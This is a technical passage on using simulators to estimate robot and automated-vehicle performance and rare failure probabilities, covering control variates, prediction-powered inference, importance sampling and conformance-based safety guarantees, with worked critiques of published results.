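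For the walking robot, training the network on 50 of the 200 pairs raised the correlation from 0.07 to 0.62. Most of this improvement probably came from the commanded velocity, which the network also received, because the simulated result alone had predicted almost nothing. A network that used only the commanded velocity might have done nearly as well.

The gain in precision was also much smaller than the paper suggests. It reports that matching the reduced variance without simulation would have taken 38% more real tests. This figure appears to be 200 / 145, since by the paper's formula 145 pairs with a correlation of 0.62 give the same precision as 200 real runs. But it leaves out the 50 pairs used to train the network. Counting them brings the total to 195 pairs, which saves five real runs. The reported variances also imply a small gain. The variance was 2.048 × 10⁻⁵ without simulation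 and 1.926 × 10⁻⁵ with the better of two networks, which used 40 pairs for training. The ratio is 1.06, equivalent to 6% more real tests.

If n_est of the n pairs remain after training, a correlator with correlation ρ_new is worthwhile only if

(n / n_est) × (1 − (k / (k + n_est)) ρ_new²) < 1 − (k / (k + n)) ρ².

The condition in *Sim2Val* omits the factor n / n_est, which accounts for having fewer pairs left for the estimate after some are used to train the correlator. Training pairs also matter in the scenes near long vehicles, where the paper reports that a correlator lowers the number of pairs needed from 350 to 303. If the correlator was trained on 143 pairs, as in the paper's plots for this case, the total is 446, more than the 350 needed without it.

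Training the correlator on other data leaves more pairs for the estimate. At intersections, Luo and colleagues added pairs from other kinds of scene to the training set, and the correlator reduced the variance by up to 35%, compared with up to 22% for the plain method. Correlators trained entirely on other kinds of scene also helped, and training them used none of the pairs needed for the estimate.

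### Prediction-powered inference

Statisticians developed a closely related method for combining a few reliable measurements with many machine-made predictions, for example a few galaxies classified by people and many classified by a program. It is called prediction-powered inference. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, apply it to robots under the name SureSim. In its basic form, the estimate is

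average of the simulated results + average of (real − simulated) over the pairs.

The second term is called the rectifier because it corrects the simulator's bias. In the warehouse example it is −12 points, which gives the estimate of 60%. Basic prediction-powered inference is therefore the control-variate estimator with β fixed at 1. A later version, PPI++, sets β from the data.

Because the basic method fixes β, even unlimited simulation helps only if the difference between real and simulated results varies less than the real results alone. If real and simulated results have the same variance, their correlation must be above 0.5. Below that, the method gives a worse estimate than using only the real results.

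SureSim adds a stronger kind of confidence interval. Luo and colleagues use either a normal approximation or Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution but gives much wider intervals. At 95% confidence, the interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side with the normal approximation and 4.47 with Chebyshev, or ±8 and ±18 points in the warehouse example. Both calculations need the true variance, and with few pairs the estimated variance may be too small. The interval then misses the true average more often than it should.

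SureSim's intervals hold for any number of runs and require only that scores lie between known limits. They come from an imaginary betting game:

1. Take a candidate value for the true average, such as 0.8.
2. Give a gambler one unit of money. Before each result, the gambler bets on whether it will be above or below 0.8, at odds that are fair if the true average is 0.8.
3. In a fair game, the chance of ever multiplying the money tenfold is at most 10%. If the gambler manages it, reject 0.8.
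4. Repeat this for all other candidates. Those that remain form a 90% confidence interval.

For SureSim, the results in this game are simulated scores, corrected wherever a real trial exists. The team randomly picks n of the n + N simulated scenarios for real trials and multiplies each correction by (n + N)/n to account for the scenarios without real trials.

### SureSim's savings and a case without any

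Badithela and colleagues tested two learned controllers on a robot arm that moves objects onto a plate or into a box. They used about 120 real objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a 3D model of each from a single photograph. The extra simulated runs used up to about 2,100 other 3D models. One controller, a diffusion policy, had learned only to put a tomato on a plate, and they measured how well it handled other objects. The other was π0, a general-purpose robot model that they had trained further on seven objects. They scored each attempt from 0 to 1, with partial credit for a successful grasp.

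| Controller | Correlation | Variance of real scores | Variance of real − simulated | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | over 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | over 20% |
| π0, three starting positions | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | none |

Each test had 60 pairs. For the diffusion policy, each pair averaged five real attempts per object, so the 60 pairs represent 300 attempts. The average width of the policy's 90% interval fell from 0.187 to 0.16.

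The variances alone would suggest larger savings, of 48% and 35%, if simulation were unlimited. Part of the difference arises because the interval has to be valid for any number of runs.

The last two rows use the same simulator and controller and differ only in the range of starting positions. The robot did worse from the fourth position, both in simulation and in reality. Without that position, the real scores averaged 0.983, and the simulator couldn't predict the few remaining failures. The earlier correlation therefore came largely from the fourth position being hard. A tester could have used this fact without a simulator, by testing a fixed number of times from each position.

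Very good controllers generally cause this problem. Suppose 98.3% of real runs and 93.2% of simulated runs succeed, and every real failure also occurs in the simulator. The correlation between real and simulated outcomes is still only 0.49, because the simulator produces so many false alarms. Simulation could then reduce the number of real runs needed by at most 24%.

### Correlation across scenarios, not across controllers

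Published correlations between simulated and real results are often much higher than SureSim's, but many of them are correlations between success rates, a different measure in which each data point is a whole controller. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), researchers usually judge simulators this way. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 for a video world model, calculated from the success rates of six controllers over 90 sessions each.

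Such a figure shows that the simulator can rank controllers. A control variate instead requires the simulator to predict in which scenarios a particular controller succeeds. Suppose two controllers succeed in 90% and 50% of runs, both in simulation and in reality, but the scenarios in which each fails in simulation are unrelated to those in which it fails in reality. The simulator gets both success rates right, but the correlation across scenarios is zero for each controller, so paired runs would save no real trials.

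The correlation also depends on what the tester compares. *Multi-Fidelity Policy Gradients Stabilize Data-Scarce Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses control variates to train a robot. On a real arm, the correlation was about 0.17 for individual time steps but 0.6 for totals over whole attempts, because grasping happened at different moments in the two versions. The method applies the control variate only when the estimated correlation passes a check.

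Random variation between repeated runs also lowers the correlation, and averaging several simulations of the same scenario can restore some of it. If half the variance in simulated results is random and the correlation is 0.5, averaging 20 simulations per scenario would raise the correlation to 0.69 and the largest possible saving from 25% to 48%. Badithela and colleagues did this by simulating 20 slightly different starting positions for each real one. *Simulation-aided Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates* (2026) uses the same idea in training, where averaging K simulated outcomes divides their random variance by K. Neither method reduces the randomness of the real run.

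### When there are too few pairs to judge the simulator

In practice, β and ρ have to be estimated from the same small set of pairs that was too small to give a precise average. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, calculate what this costs. For normally distributed results and unlimited simulation, choosing β from n pairs improves the estimate only if the correlation exceeds

1 / √(n − 2).

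The threshold is 0.24 for 20 pairs, 0.13 for 60 and 0.071 for 200. The walking robot's correlation of 0.073 was barely above the threshold for 200 pairs. A correlation estimated from that many pairs is uncertain by about 0.07, so the true value could easily be zero.

The usual calculation doesn't show this loss. Mani and colleagues prove that if a tester uses the same pairs to choose β and to estimate the variance, the estimate is always smaller than the one made without simulation, even when the true variance is larger. In their experiment with predicted protein structures, intervals from 20 labelled examples contained the true value only 87% of the time, less often than ordinary intervals with the same stated confidence. Badithela and colleagues also found that the coverage of control-variate intervals could get worse as they added simulated runs.

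One remedy is cross-fitting, in which the tester splits the pairs in half, chooses β on each half, applies it to the other half and averages the two estimates. This removes the bias, but each β now comes from half as many pairs, which raises the threshold for 20 pairs to 0.35.

*Beyond Binary Success* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily a small sample can mislead. It used basic prediction-powered inference to evaluate two robot controllers on a difficult grasping task, with three separate estimates for each controller. Each estimate used 20 pairs and 1,000 extra simulations. Compared with using the real runs alone, this reduced the standard deviation of the three estimates from 11.5 to 2.6 points for one controller and from 5.8 to 2.9 for the other.

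The paired counts don't support such a large improvement. For the first controller, the combined 60 pairs were:

| | Simulated success | Simulated failure |
|---|---|---|
| Real success | 29 | 12 |
| Real failure | 7 | 12 |

For the first controller, the simulator and robot disagreed in 19 of 60 pairs, and the correlation between their results is 0.32. The variance of real minus simulated results is 0.310, compared with 0.216 for the real results alone. With 20 pairs, the correction should therefore increase the standard deviation of the estimate from about 10.4 to 12.4 points. Choosing the best β would have reduced the variance by about 10%. For the second controller, the correlation is 0.48, and the correction should make almost no difference. Much of the reported improvement was probably luck, because three estimates are too few to measure a standard deviation reliably.

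### Using data without pairs

Exact pairs can be hard to get. Simulating a real attempt at stacking blocks, for example, requires knowing exactly where the blocks were. Luo, Watson and colleagues (2026) extend Sim2Val to unpaired data in *X4Val*. They train a neural network to predict the real result from a description of the scenario, such as a camera image of the starting position. The training data can come from simulators, older versions of the controller or other regions.

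The estimate is the network's average prediction over many scenarios without real results, plus the average of (real − predicted) over scenarios with them. An inaccurate network makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, provided the network wasn't trained on the results used for the correction. Cross-fitting meets this condition while using every real result for both training and correction, because it compares each result with a prediction from a network trained only on other results.

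In one test, the team estimated the average performance of a new version of a driving controller. They had results from 200 scenarios for the new version and 1,000 for each of five earlier versions, plus 257 further scenarios without results. The "real" results were closed-loop simulations. The variance of the estimate fell by 38.4%, close to the 38.7% that the formula for an ordinary control variate gives for this number of scenarios and the reported correlation of about 0.83. With unlimited extra scenarios, the formula gives 69%, so collecting more scenarios would probably have helped more than improving the network.

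In another test, the team estimated the average error in Germany of a controller trained in the United States. The network learned partly from American results, and the variance fell by 15 to 20%. For block stacking, the network learned from 5,000 simulated attempts by a different controller and 100 real attempts, and it also reduced the variance.

Another approach uses simulators to set the bets in the imaginary game behind SureSim's intervals. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (Mahboob, Chen and Weng, 2026) first used bets to weight real results. The method needs no pairs, only each simulator's average and variance. A new result gets little weight once the running average matches what the simulators predict, so the estimate tends to settle near that prediction. This reduces the error if the prediction is good but introduces bias otherwise.

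*Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process* (Chen and Weng, 2026) avoids this problem by using the simulators only to set the gambler's stakes. The confidence interval is valid for any stakes chosen before the result is known, so a bad simulator only makes it wider. It also remains valid if the team checks it after every run and stops when it is narrow enough, which would invalidate an ordinary interval. However, even the best possible stakes depend only on the average and variance of the real results, so this method, unlike paired runs, can't remove any of the variation between real scenarios. The simulators mainly help early on, when there are too few real results to choose good stakes.

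### Assumptions behind the estimates

All the methods that correct simulated results with real ones assume that both sets of scenarios come from the conditions the average is meant to describe. Runs from a failure search violate this assumption, as do recordings that a company kept because something interesting happened. Luo and colleagues name such selection as a common problem with real driving data. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) chooses the most informative next trial within a budget of 100 real-robot runs. A plain average of trials chosen this way would generally be biased, so the tester has to correct for how they were chosen.

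SureSim's experiment may not fully meet this condition, because the extra simulations used different objects from the pairs. For π0 with four starting positions, the simulated score averaged 0.820 on the paired objects and 0.772 on the extra ones. These figures are averages over 100 random selections of pairs, so chance in the selection probably doesn't explain the difference. The correction lowers the estimated real score from 0.825 to about 0.777. If the extra objects were harder than those the robot is meant to handle, the lower figure is wrong, and the confidence interval doesn't account for that error. Badithela and colleagues acknowledge that no large collection of real objects with matching 3D models exists yet.

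The controller also has to stay the same, as it does for SimFusion's classifier. After an update, pairs from the old version can still help choose β or train a predictor, but the correction requires real runs of the new version.

These methods estimate an average, which can hide a serious weakness. A robot that succeeds in 99% of attempts by day and 60% at night averages about 95% if a tenth of its attempts are at night. Separate estimates for day and night would reveal the problem, but each would have fewer pairs. A failure rate is also an average, so in principle the same formulas apply, but if a controller fails once in 100,000 runs, 200 pairs will almost certainly contain no real failure. The real results are then all identical, so there is no correlation to estimate.

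## Estimating the probability of rare failures

A tester can estimate a failure rate by running randomly chosen scenarios and counting the failures, but this takes a great many runs if failures are rare. When the true failure probability is p, the relative standard error after n independent runs is

√((1 − p) / (np)).

Estimating a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 with an error of 10% takes about a million runs by plain sampling. The precision depends almost entirely on the number of failures observed, which would be about 100. At 30 seconds per run, as in Sorokin and colleagues' detailed braking test, a million runs would keep one computer busy for almost a year. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) point out in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* that plain sampling may need billions of runs when the probability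 is 1 in a billion. An error of 10% would take 100 billion runs.

### Why correlation helps less with rare failures

To estimate a failure rate with control variates, the simulators' pass/fail results (1 for a failure, 0 for a pass) need to correlate, not just their margins. Chaudhuri and Willcox stress this in *Enabling risk and reliability analysis in next-generation computational tools via multifidelity methods* (2026).

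Suppose each simulator fails in 1% of scenarios, and half of these failures coincide. Both then fail in 0.5% of scenarios, and the correlation is

ρ = (0.005 − 0.01²) / (0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 0.49.

Even unlimited coarse runs reduce the variance by at most ρ², or about a quarter, where ρ is the correlation between failures in the coarse and detailed simulators. For rarer failures, ρ is almost exactly the share of one simulator's failures that also occur in the other. If that share is still half at a failure probability of 1 in 10,000, the tester needs 750,000 detailed runs instead of a million. Reducing the number to 1,000 would require a share of 99.95%.

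### Importance sampling

Importance sampling changes which scenarios the detailed simulator runs. The tester deliberately picks dangerous scenarios more often than they occur in traffic, then gives each result less weight to compensate. A coarse simulator can help to find those scenarios:

1. Draw many scenarios from their natural distribution p and run them in the coarse simulator.
2. Fit a new distribution q to the scenarios that failed, for example a mixture of several bell-shaped distributions.
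3. Draw N scenarios from q and run them in the detailed simulator.
4. Compute the weighted average

estimate = (1/N) Σ F(xᵢ) p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ),

where F(x) is 1 if scenario x fails in the detailed simulator and 0 if it doesn't. If q picks a scenario 100 times as often as it occurs in traffic, a failure there counts as one hundredth of a failure.

Sampling only from the region where failures occur can greatly reduce the number of detailed runs needed. Suppose all failures lie in a region that contains 1 in 1,000 scenarios, and a tenth of the scenarios in that region fail, so the overall failure probability is 1 in 10,000. To estimate this probability with a relative error of 10%, a tester needs about 900 detailed runs if they sample only from the region, compared with about a million if they sample from all scenarios.

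The estimate is unbiased if q(x) is above zero for every scenario that can occur and that fails in the detailed simulator. Under this condition, as Chaudhuri and Willcox explain, errors in the coarse simulator make the estimate less precise but don't bias it. The coarse simulator only influences which scenarios are run in the detailed simulator, whose results determine what counts as a failure.

In the braking example, the car travels at 10 m/s, pedestrian distances are spread evenly between 5 and 25 m, and the coarse simulator shows collisions only below 6.25 m. If the tester samples only there, q breaks the condition. Every detailed run ends in a collision and has a weight of 0.0625, so the estimate is exactly 6.25% with no variation between runs, but the true probability is about 32%. Sampling every distance below 12.25 m, where the coarse margin is less than 6 m, fixes this. About 87%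 of the runs then end in a collision, the estimate is correct on average, and it needs a fifteenth as many runs as plain sampling.

A program can learn q for importance sampling from detailed runs alone, without a coarse simulator. Delecki and colleagues did this for four problems with failure probabilities between 2 and 7 in 100,000, including a car approaching a crosswalk and a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. They used 50,000 runs for each estimate, far fewer than plain sampling needs, but at 30 seconds per run that would still take more than two weeks. A coarse simulator can handle much of the search for failures if the controller fails under roughly the same conditions in both simulators.

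### Sampling with the Langevin method

A mixture of bell-shaped distributions becomes hard to fit when a scenario has many parameters. Cheng and Doostan (2025), in *Langevin Bi-fidelity Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation*, avoid fitting one by computing q directly from the coarse simulator's margin h(x), which is negative for a failure:

q(x) = p(x) exp(−ℓ tanh h(x)) / Z

The function tanh maps the margin to a value between −1 and 1, so all clearly safe scenarios get about the same value, as do all clear failures. The number ℓ sets how strongly q favours failures. Z makes the probabilities add up to 1, and the program typically estimates it from about a million coarse runs. Because q is positive wherever p is, it meets the condition for an unbiased estimate.

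To draw scenarios from q, the program takes a random walk through the space of scenarios:

x_new = x + τ ∇log q(x) + √(2τ) × random noise

The middle term moves each step towards scenarios that are more likely under q, and the noise keeps the walk from getting stuck at one of them. The program rejects some steps so that, in the long run, the walk visits scenarios with the frequencies given by q. The walk uses only the coarse simulator, but it needs the gradient of the coarse margin, which is how the margin changes with each parameter. Simple formulas and neural-network surrogates provide this gradient. Many driving simulators don't, and robustness values have kinks where the gradient jumps.

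A larger ℓ produces more failures per detailed run, but it also makes missed failures more harmful. With ℓ = 3.26, a value from one experiment, the program would pick a pedestrian at 5 m about 400 times as often as one at 9 m, relative to how often each occurs. Yet the car hits both in the detailed simulator. Cheng and Doostan's upper limit on the variance multiplies the probability of missed failures by almost e^ℓ, or about 25 here.

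One way to choose ℓ is to use about 100 detailed trial runs, but at a failure probability of 1 in 10,000, there is a 99% chance that none of them fails, in which case ℓ can't be chosen. Another way is to use only coarse runs, but this can't account for failures that the coarse runs miss.

The experiments covered engineering problems and artificial functions, with no controllers:

- Water flow through a borehole, with 8 inputs. The coarse model's own failure probability was off by 5%, and the combined estimate by 0.3%. In a version with rarer failures and a worse coarse model, the errors were 36% and 1%.
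- An artificial function with 1,000 inputs. The error fell from 64% to about 20%, and the method clearly beat plain sampling only up to about 300 detailed runs.
- A loaded beam, with 4 inputs. The coarse model ignored holes in the beam. The value of ℓ chosen from coarse runs worked better than the one chosen from trial runs.
- Heat flow with 400 inputs and a neural network as the coarse model. With fewer than 100 detailed runs, the error fell only from 85% to 65%.

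Cheng and Doostan also found a bias of about 2% in the two problems with the most inputs, because the random walk follows q only approximately. In the 1,000-input problem, over 10,000 steps, the noise typically moves each input by only about a fifth of its range. The sampled scenarios are therefore similar to each other, which probably explains much of the remaining 20% error.

The failure probabilities were between 1% and 5%, so none of the experiments tested truly rare failures. The team also adjusted the coarse model's failure threshold until that model failed about as often as they expected the detailed model to. In the braking example, this would give the stricter pass mark of 5.08 m. But a tester needs a rough idea of the detailed model's failure rate to do this, and no threshold helps if the coarse model leaves out the cause of a failure.

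### When the coarse simulator misses a whole region

Suppose the controller fails in two separate regions in the detailed simulator. Region A has a probability of 0.0001, and the controller fails there in both simulators. Region B has a probability of 0.00005, and the coarse simulator misses the failures there, perhaps because it doesn't simulate the camera. The true failure probability is 0.00015.

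For each of 1,000 detailed runs, the tester has a 90% chance of drawing the scenario from a distribution fitted to region A and a 10% chance of drawing it from the original distribution. Any possible scenario can therefore be sampled, and the estimate is unbiased.

About 900 runs land in region A, each with a weight of about 0.00011, and together they give an estimate of 0.0001. Only about 100 runs come from the original distribution, so the chance that any of them hits region B is

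1 − (1 − 0.00005)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.5%.

In the other 99.5% of cases, the tester reports a failure probability that is a third too low. The apparent standard error is only about 1%, because the tester calculates it from runs that never reached region B, but the true standard error is about 470%. When a run does reach B, it has a weight of 10 and adds 0.01 to the estimate, making it 67 times the true value. The estimate is correct on average only because these rare, large overestimates balance the usual underestimates.

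More runs from the original distribution would help, but the tester would need about 60,000 for a 95% chance of hitting region B at least once. If none of 100 such runs fails, the tester can say with 95% confidence only that the probability of a failure outside region A is below about 3%, which is 200 times the true total failure probability.

One of Delecki and colleagues' test problems was a pendulum that can fall to the left or to the right. A standard method, which used runs of a single simulator to learn where to sample, pushed the pendulum in only one direction. Its estimates were 54% too low on average but varied by only about 5% between ten repetitions, so repeating the procedure would not have revealed the error. Their own method, which chooses each push according to the pendulum's current position and speed, found both kinds of fall, and its estimates were 4% too low on average.

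*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator with error guarantees for a finite number of samples. Such guarantees can prevent false confidence but can't make up for missing information. In the two-region example, the weights can be as large as 10. Hoeffding's inequality accounts for this and gives an upper limit of about 0.39 for the failure probability at 95% confidence, which is valid but too high to be useful.

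It is much more useful to find region B some other way, for example with adaptive stress testing in the detailed simulator. If the tester then draws 45% of the runs from each region and 10% from the original distribution, 1,000 runs give the correct total with a standard error of about 1.5%.

### Surrogate vehicle models and sparse control variates

Testers of automated vehicles can use a simplified model of the car, called a surrogate model, to identify which traffic situations are dangerous for it. *Adaptive Safety Evaluation for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) uses three surrogate models, each a simple formula that computes a car's acceleration from quantities such as its speed and the gap ahead.

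In one test, the automated car drives in the right lane and approaches a slower car in the left lane. The slower car may cut in, and the automated car may then hit it from behind. A run lasts up to 20 seconds with ten updates per second, so a scenario consists of about 1,400 numbers. Importance sampling over all of them would give wildly varying weights, because each weight is a product of ratios, one for each update.

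The program therefore changes the traffic only at critical moments. For each possible action of the other car, it multiplies the action's probability in real traffic by the surrogate models' estimate of the probability that the action leads to a crash. When this product is high, the program picks dangerous actions more often than real drivers do. At all other moments, the traffic follows probabilities from recorded driving, so the weight doesn't change.

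The three surrogate models differ in which actions they predict to be dangerous, so the program samples from a mixture of their distributions, q = α₁q₁ + α₂q₂ + α₃q₃. If one surrogate is inaccurate, some of the runs are wasted, but control variates can recover part of the lost precision after the runs finish. Each ratio qⱼ/q has an expected value of exactly 1 under q, so its deviation from 1 can serve as a control variate and requires no extra simulation. The program regresses the weighted results on these deviations and subtracts the variation they explain.

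The number of possible control variates grows exponentially with the number of updates. Ten surrogate models and 100 updates would give 10¹⁰². Yang and colleagues make the control variates "sparse" by using only the critical moments. They group the runs by their number of critical moments and fit a separate regression for each group.

The table shows the average number of tests it took to get a confidence interval within 30% of the estimated crash rate. Each average is taken over 200 random orderings of the test results.

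| Method | Tests needed in one sequence | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Natural traffic | 121 million | 120 million |
| Dangerous actions at critical moments | 6.76 million | 8.71 million |
| The same with sparse control variates | 592,000 | 1.29 million |

The first row corresponds to roughly one crash in four million tests. Control variates reduced the number of tests needed by a factor of 11.4 in the single sequence but 6.8 on average. With other versions of the tested car, the average factor ranged from 7.3 to 13.4. The gain was smallest in the main test because one of the surrogate models there was identical to the tested car, so the sampling was already good and left less for the control variates to correct. The earlier study *Adaptive Testing for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2022) reported a factor of about 30 in a simpler overtaking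 test with almost fixed starting conditions.

The remaining 1.29 million tests, at 30 seconds each, would still take one computer more than a year. The tested cars were also car-following formulas, much like the surrogates. A learned controller that works from camera images can fail because it doesn't detect the other car, and none of these surrogates can predict that. The program would leave the traffic at its natural frequencies when this happens, so these crashes would be as hard to find as region B.

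### Choosing runs by their effect on the accident rate

A third approach estimates the accident rate from a statistical model of both simulators. *An adaptive multi-fidelity sampling framework for safety analysis* (Gong, Feng and Pan, 2022) uses linked Gaussian processes like those in multi-fidelity Bayesian optimisation, with η fixed at 1. But it chooses each run to most improve the estimate of the accident rate, rather than to find the worst scenario.

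If P(x) is the model's probability of an accident in scenario x, the uncertainty of the verdict is √(P(x)(1 − P(x))). It is 0.5 when both verdicts are equally likely and zero when the model is certain. The program adds up this uncertainty over all scenarios, weighted by how often each occurs:

U = ∫ √(P(x)(1 − P(x))) p(x) dx

The method then picks the scenario and simulator with the largest expected reduction in U per unit of computing time. A scenario that is certain to end in a crash is not worth simulating, however severe the crash, because the result would not change the estimate. Most of the detailed runs are therefore of scenarios near the boundary between safety and accidents.

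In the test, another car cuts in ahead of the automated car, which uses a standard car-following formula. Each scenario has two parameters, the gap and the difference in speed, and 414,770 recorded cut-ins show how often each combination occurs. A gap below 3 m counts as an accident, which happens in about 0.15% of cases. The detailed simulator uses time steps of 0.2 seconds, and the coarse versions use longer ones. The table below measures computation in units of one detailed run, and its last column shows the total computation at which about 70% of repeated searches were within 10% of the true rate.

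| Coarse time step | Cost of a coarse run | Error of the coarse simulator alone | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coarse simulator | – | – | 82 |
| 0.5 s | 0.4 | 8% too low | 42 |
| 1 s | 0.2 | 19% too low | 38 |
| 2 s | 0.1 | 25% too low | 39 |
| 5 s | 0.04 | 217% too high | over 60 |

Plain sampling would need about 70,000 detailed runs for similar precision, so most of the reduction in computation comes from the statistical model and the choice of scenarios. A reasonable coarse simulator then halves the remaining computation. The version with 5-second steps produced false accidents throughout one region of scenarios. The program made fewer coarse runs per detailed run with this version than with the 2-second version, even though each coarse run took less computation, but the initial 200 coarse runs had already misled the statistical model.

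The final accident rate comes from the fitted model, not from reweighted detailed runs, so any error in the model affects the estimate directly. The method works well for two parameters and a car whose behaviour changes smoothly, but less well for sudden failures, such as when the perception network misses pedestrians only between 14 and 15 m.

In *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) applied a similar method to a neural network that detects runways in camera images. They varied the aircraft's approach angle and its distance from the runway, and fitted a surrogate model to yes-or-no results from a single simulator. A coarse simulator that supplies the runway's exact position would not have helped, because it would bypass the network.

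Other methods, such as the one in *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026), use the statistical model only to choose where to sample, then estimate the failure probability from weighted runs of the detailed simulator. This corrects the model's errors in the regions sampled, but it requires more runs of that simulator than estimating the probability directly from the model.

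## Carrying a safety guarantee from a model to the real system

Unlike an estimated failure rate, a proof can rule out failure in a particular scenario, but only for the model it describes. The earlier proof showed that in the coarse braking simulator, a car at up to 10 m/s always stops in time for a pedestrian at least 7 m away. That claim was false in the detailed simulator. To carry a guarantee from one simulator to the other, a tester needs a limit on how much their behavior can differ.

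### A margin larger than the gap

Suppose the positions in a simulator and its reference never differ by more than D at any moment of the same scenario. The distance between the car and a stationary pedestrian then also differs by at most D. The robustness value comes from such distances by taking minimums and maximums and flipping signs, and none of these operations can enlarge the difference. For instance, if every number in a list changes by at most D, so does the smallest. Therefore

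robustness value in the reference ≥ robustness value in the simulator − D,

and any run with a simulated margin above D is safe in the reference. If the simulated margin is smaller than D, the run may or may not be safe.

At 10 m/s, the gap between the two simulated cars is largest once both have stopped, at 5.08 m. With a pedestrian 30 m ahead, the coarse margin is 23.75 m, so the detailed margin must be at least 18.67 m. The same argument repairs the failed proof. For all speeds up to 10 m/s, the largest gap, D, is at most 5.08 m, and the coarse margin exceeds that whenever the pedestrian is more than 11.33 m away. The detailed car therefore stops in time in all those scenarios, which don't need to be run.

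The argument holds only if the robustness value changes no faster than the positions do. If the simulator can misplace both the car and the pedestrian by D, the distance between them can be wrong by 2D, so the tester has to subtract twice as much from the robustness value. The problem is worse for properties about time to collision, because a small error in speed can change that time a lot. A car 2 m behind another and closing at 0.1 m/s is 20 seconds from a collision, but at 0.2 m/s it is 10 seconds away.

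### Conformance

Control engineers have a formal version of this argument, in which two systems "conform" if the same inputs always produce similar outputs. *Conformance Testing as Falsification for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Abbas, Hoxha and colleagues, 2014) allows for differences in both value and timing. Two trajectories are (τ, ε)-close if, for every moment on either one, the other comes within ε of the same value less than τ seconds earlier or later. Two systems conform if this holds for every starting state and input. For systems that jump between modes, such as a car changing gears, the definition compares only moments at which both trajectories have made the same number of jumps.

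The time tolerance τ matters for signals that change suddenly. In the detailed braking simulator, the brakes take hold 0.3 seconds late, so during that time the brake signal is on in one simulator and off in the other. With τ slightly above 0.3 seconds, the two signals match. The tolerance doesn't help with the car's position, because the two simulated cars stop 5.08 m apart and stay there.

To measure conformance, Abbas and colleagues run both systems side by side and use a falsification program to look for an input that drives them too far apart. For a given τ, they repeatedly halve the range of possible ε to find the smallest value at which the search finds no violation. Because the search is finite, failing to find a violation doesn't prove that none exists. Their main example compares an engine model that uses look-up tables with one that replaces the tables with polynomials. They also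 explain that rechecking the original safety property on the second system isn't enough, because engineers don't write down everything they expect of a complex machine. Comparing whole trajectories can reveal a change that no written property covers.

*Formal property verification in a conformance testing framework* (Abbas, Mittelmann and Fainekos, 2014) gives rules for rewriting a property of the first system into a weaker one that the second system satisfies. For example, with ε = 0.4 m and τ = 0.3 seconds, "always stay at least 1 m from the pedestrian" becomes "always stay at least 0.6 m from the pedestrian", and "reach the target within 2 seconds" becomes "come within 0.4 m of the target within 2.3 seconds".

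(τ, ε)-closeness ignores the order of events within the time window, so a quick swerve left and then right can count as close to a swerve right and then left. *Quantifying Conformance using the Skorokhod Metric (full version)* (2015) uses a stricter distance that preserves the order, so it gives stronger guarantees about which properties carry over.

Even if each part of a system conforms to its model, the whole system may not. A vehicle model may match the real vehicle well for any fixed series of commands, but a controller reacts to the small differences and can make them grow. In *Towards composition of conformant systems*, Abbas and Fainekos (2015) prove a "small-gain" theorem with conditions under which systems still conform after being connected in a feedback loop. Such conditions generally require differences to shrink on their way around the loop, as they did for the lane-keeping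 car that steered back towards its course.

### Subtracting a gap measured on hardware

*Test and Evaluation of Quadrupedal Walking Gaits through Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (Akella, Ubellacker and Ames, 2022) used a real four-legged robot as the reference and compared robustness values directly instead of whole trajectories. The robot had to walk at a commanded speed between −0.2 and 0.3 m/s without overshooting it much in the first half-second, then stay close to it for another second. They used one Bayesian optimisation to search for the command with the lowest simulated robustness value, and another to search for the command at which the simulator's and robot's values differed most. Subtracting the largest difference from the lowest simulated value gives a lower limit on the robot's worst average robustness value.

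In the laboratory, this limit was 0.014 − 0.105 = −0.091 m/s. The robot's worst run scored −0.045, a failure consistent with the limit. Akella and colleagues took the negative limit as a sign that the robot would fail, but the same figures would also allow a worst value as high as 0.014 + 0.105 = +0.119. The method could neither certify this robot nor predict its failure, because the simulated margin was far smaller than the gap. The method's stated confidence also depends on the tester's choice of a bound on how irregularly the results can vary with the commanded speed.

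### What 59 trials can show

It is possible to bound the gap without assuming anything about its shape. Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, do this with random trials on hardware:

1. Send the robot to a random position and give it a random command.
2. Predict its state one model step later, and record how far the prediction is from the robot's measured state.
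3. Repeat this N times and keep the largest difference.
4. Add random disturbances of up to this size to every step of the model, and test the controller there.

Consider the gap that only 5% of trials exceed. Each trial has a 95% chance of staying below it, so all N trials stay below it with probability 0.95ᴺ. For N = 59, that is 4.8%. With 95% confidence, at least one of 59 independent trials therefore reaches this level, and a new trial exceeds the largest observed gap at most 5% of the time. In general, the confidence that a new trial exceeds it with probability at most p is

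1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

Lowering p to 1% takes 299 trials, and 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000.

One test used the Robotarium, a laboratory at Georgia Tech with small wheeled robots. The model was a unicycle, which drives in the direction it faces and can turn. After 600 trials the largest gap was 0.198, in a measure that mixes metres and radians, and the formula gives 95% confidence that at most 0.5% of new trials exceed it. The team collected 2,400 trials in total, and at least 99.5% of them stayed below this bound. For a four-legged robot, the team used 100 trials, which raises the limit on the share of new trials exceeding the largest gap to 3%.

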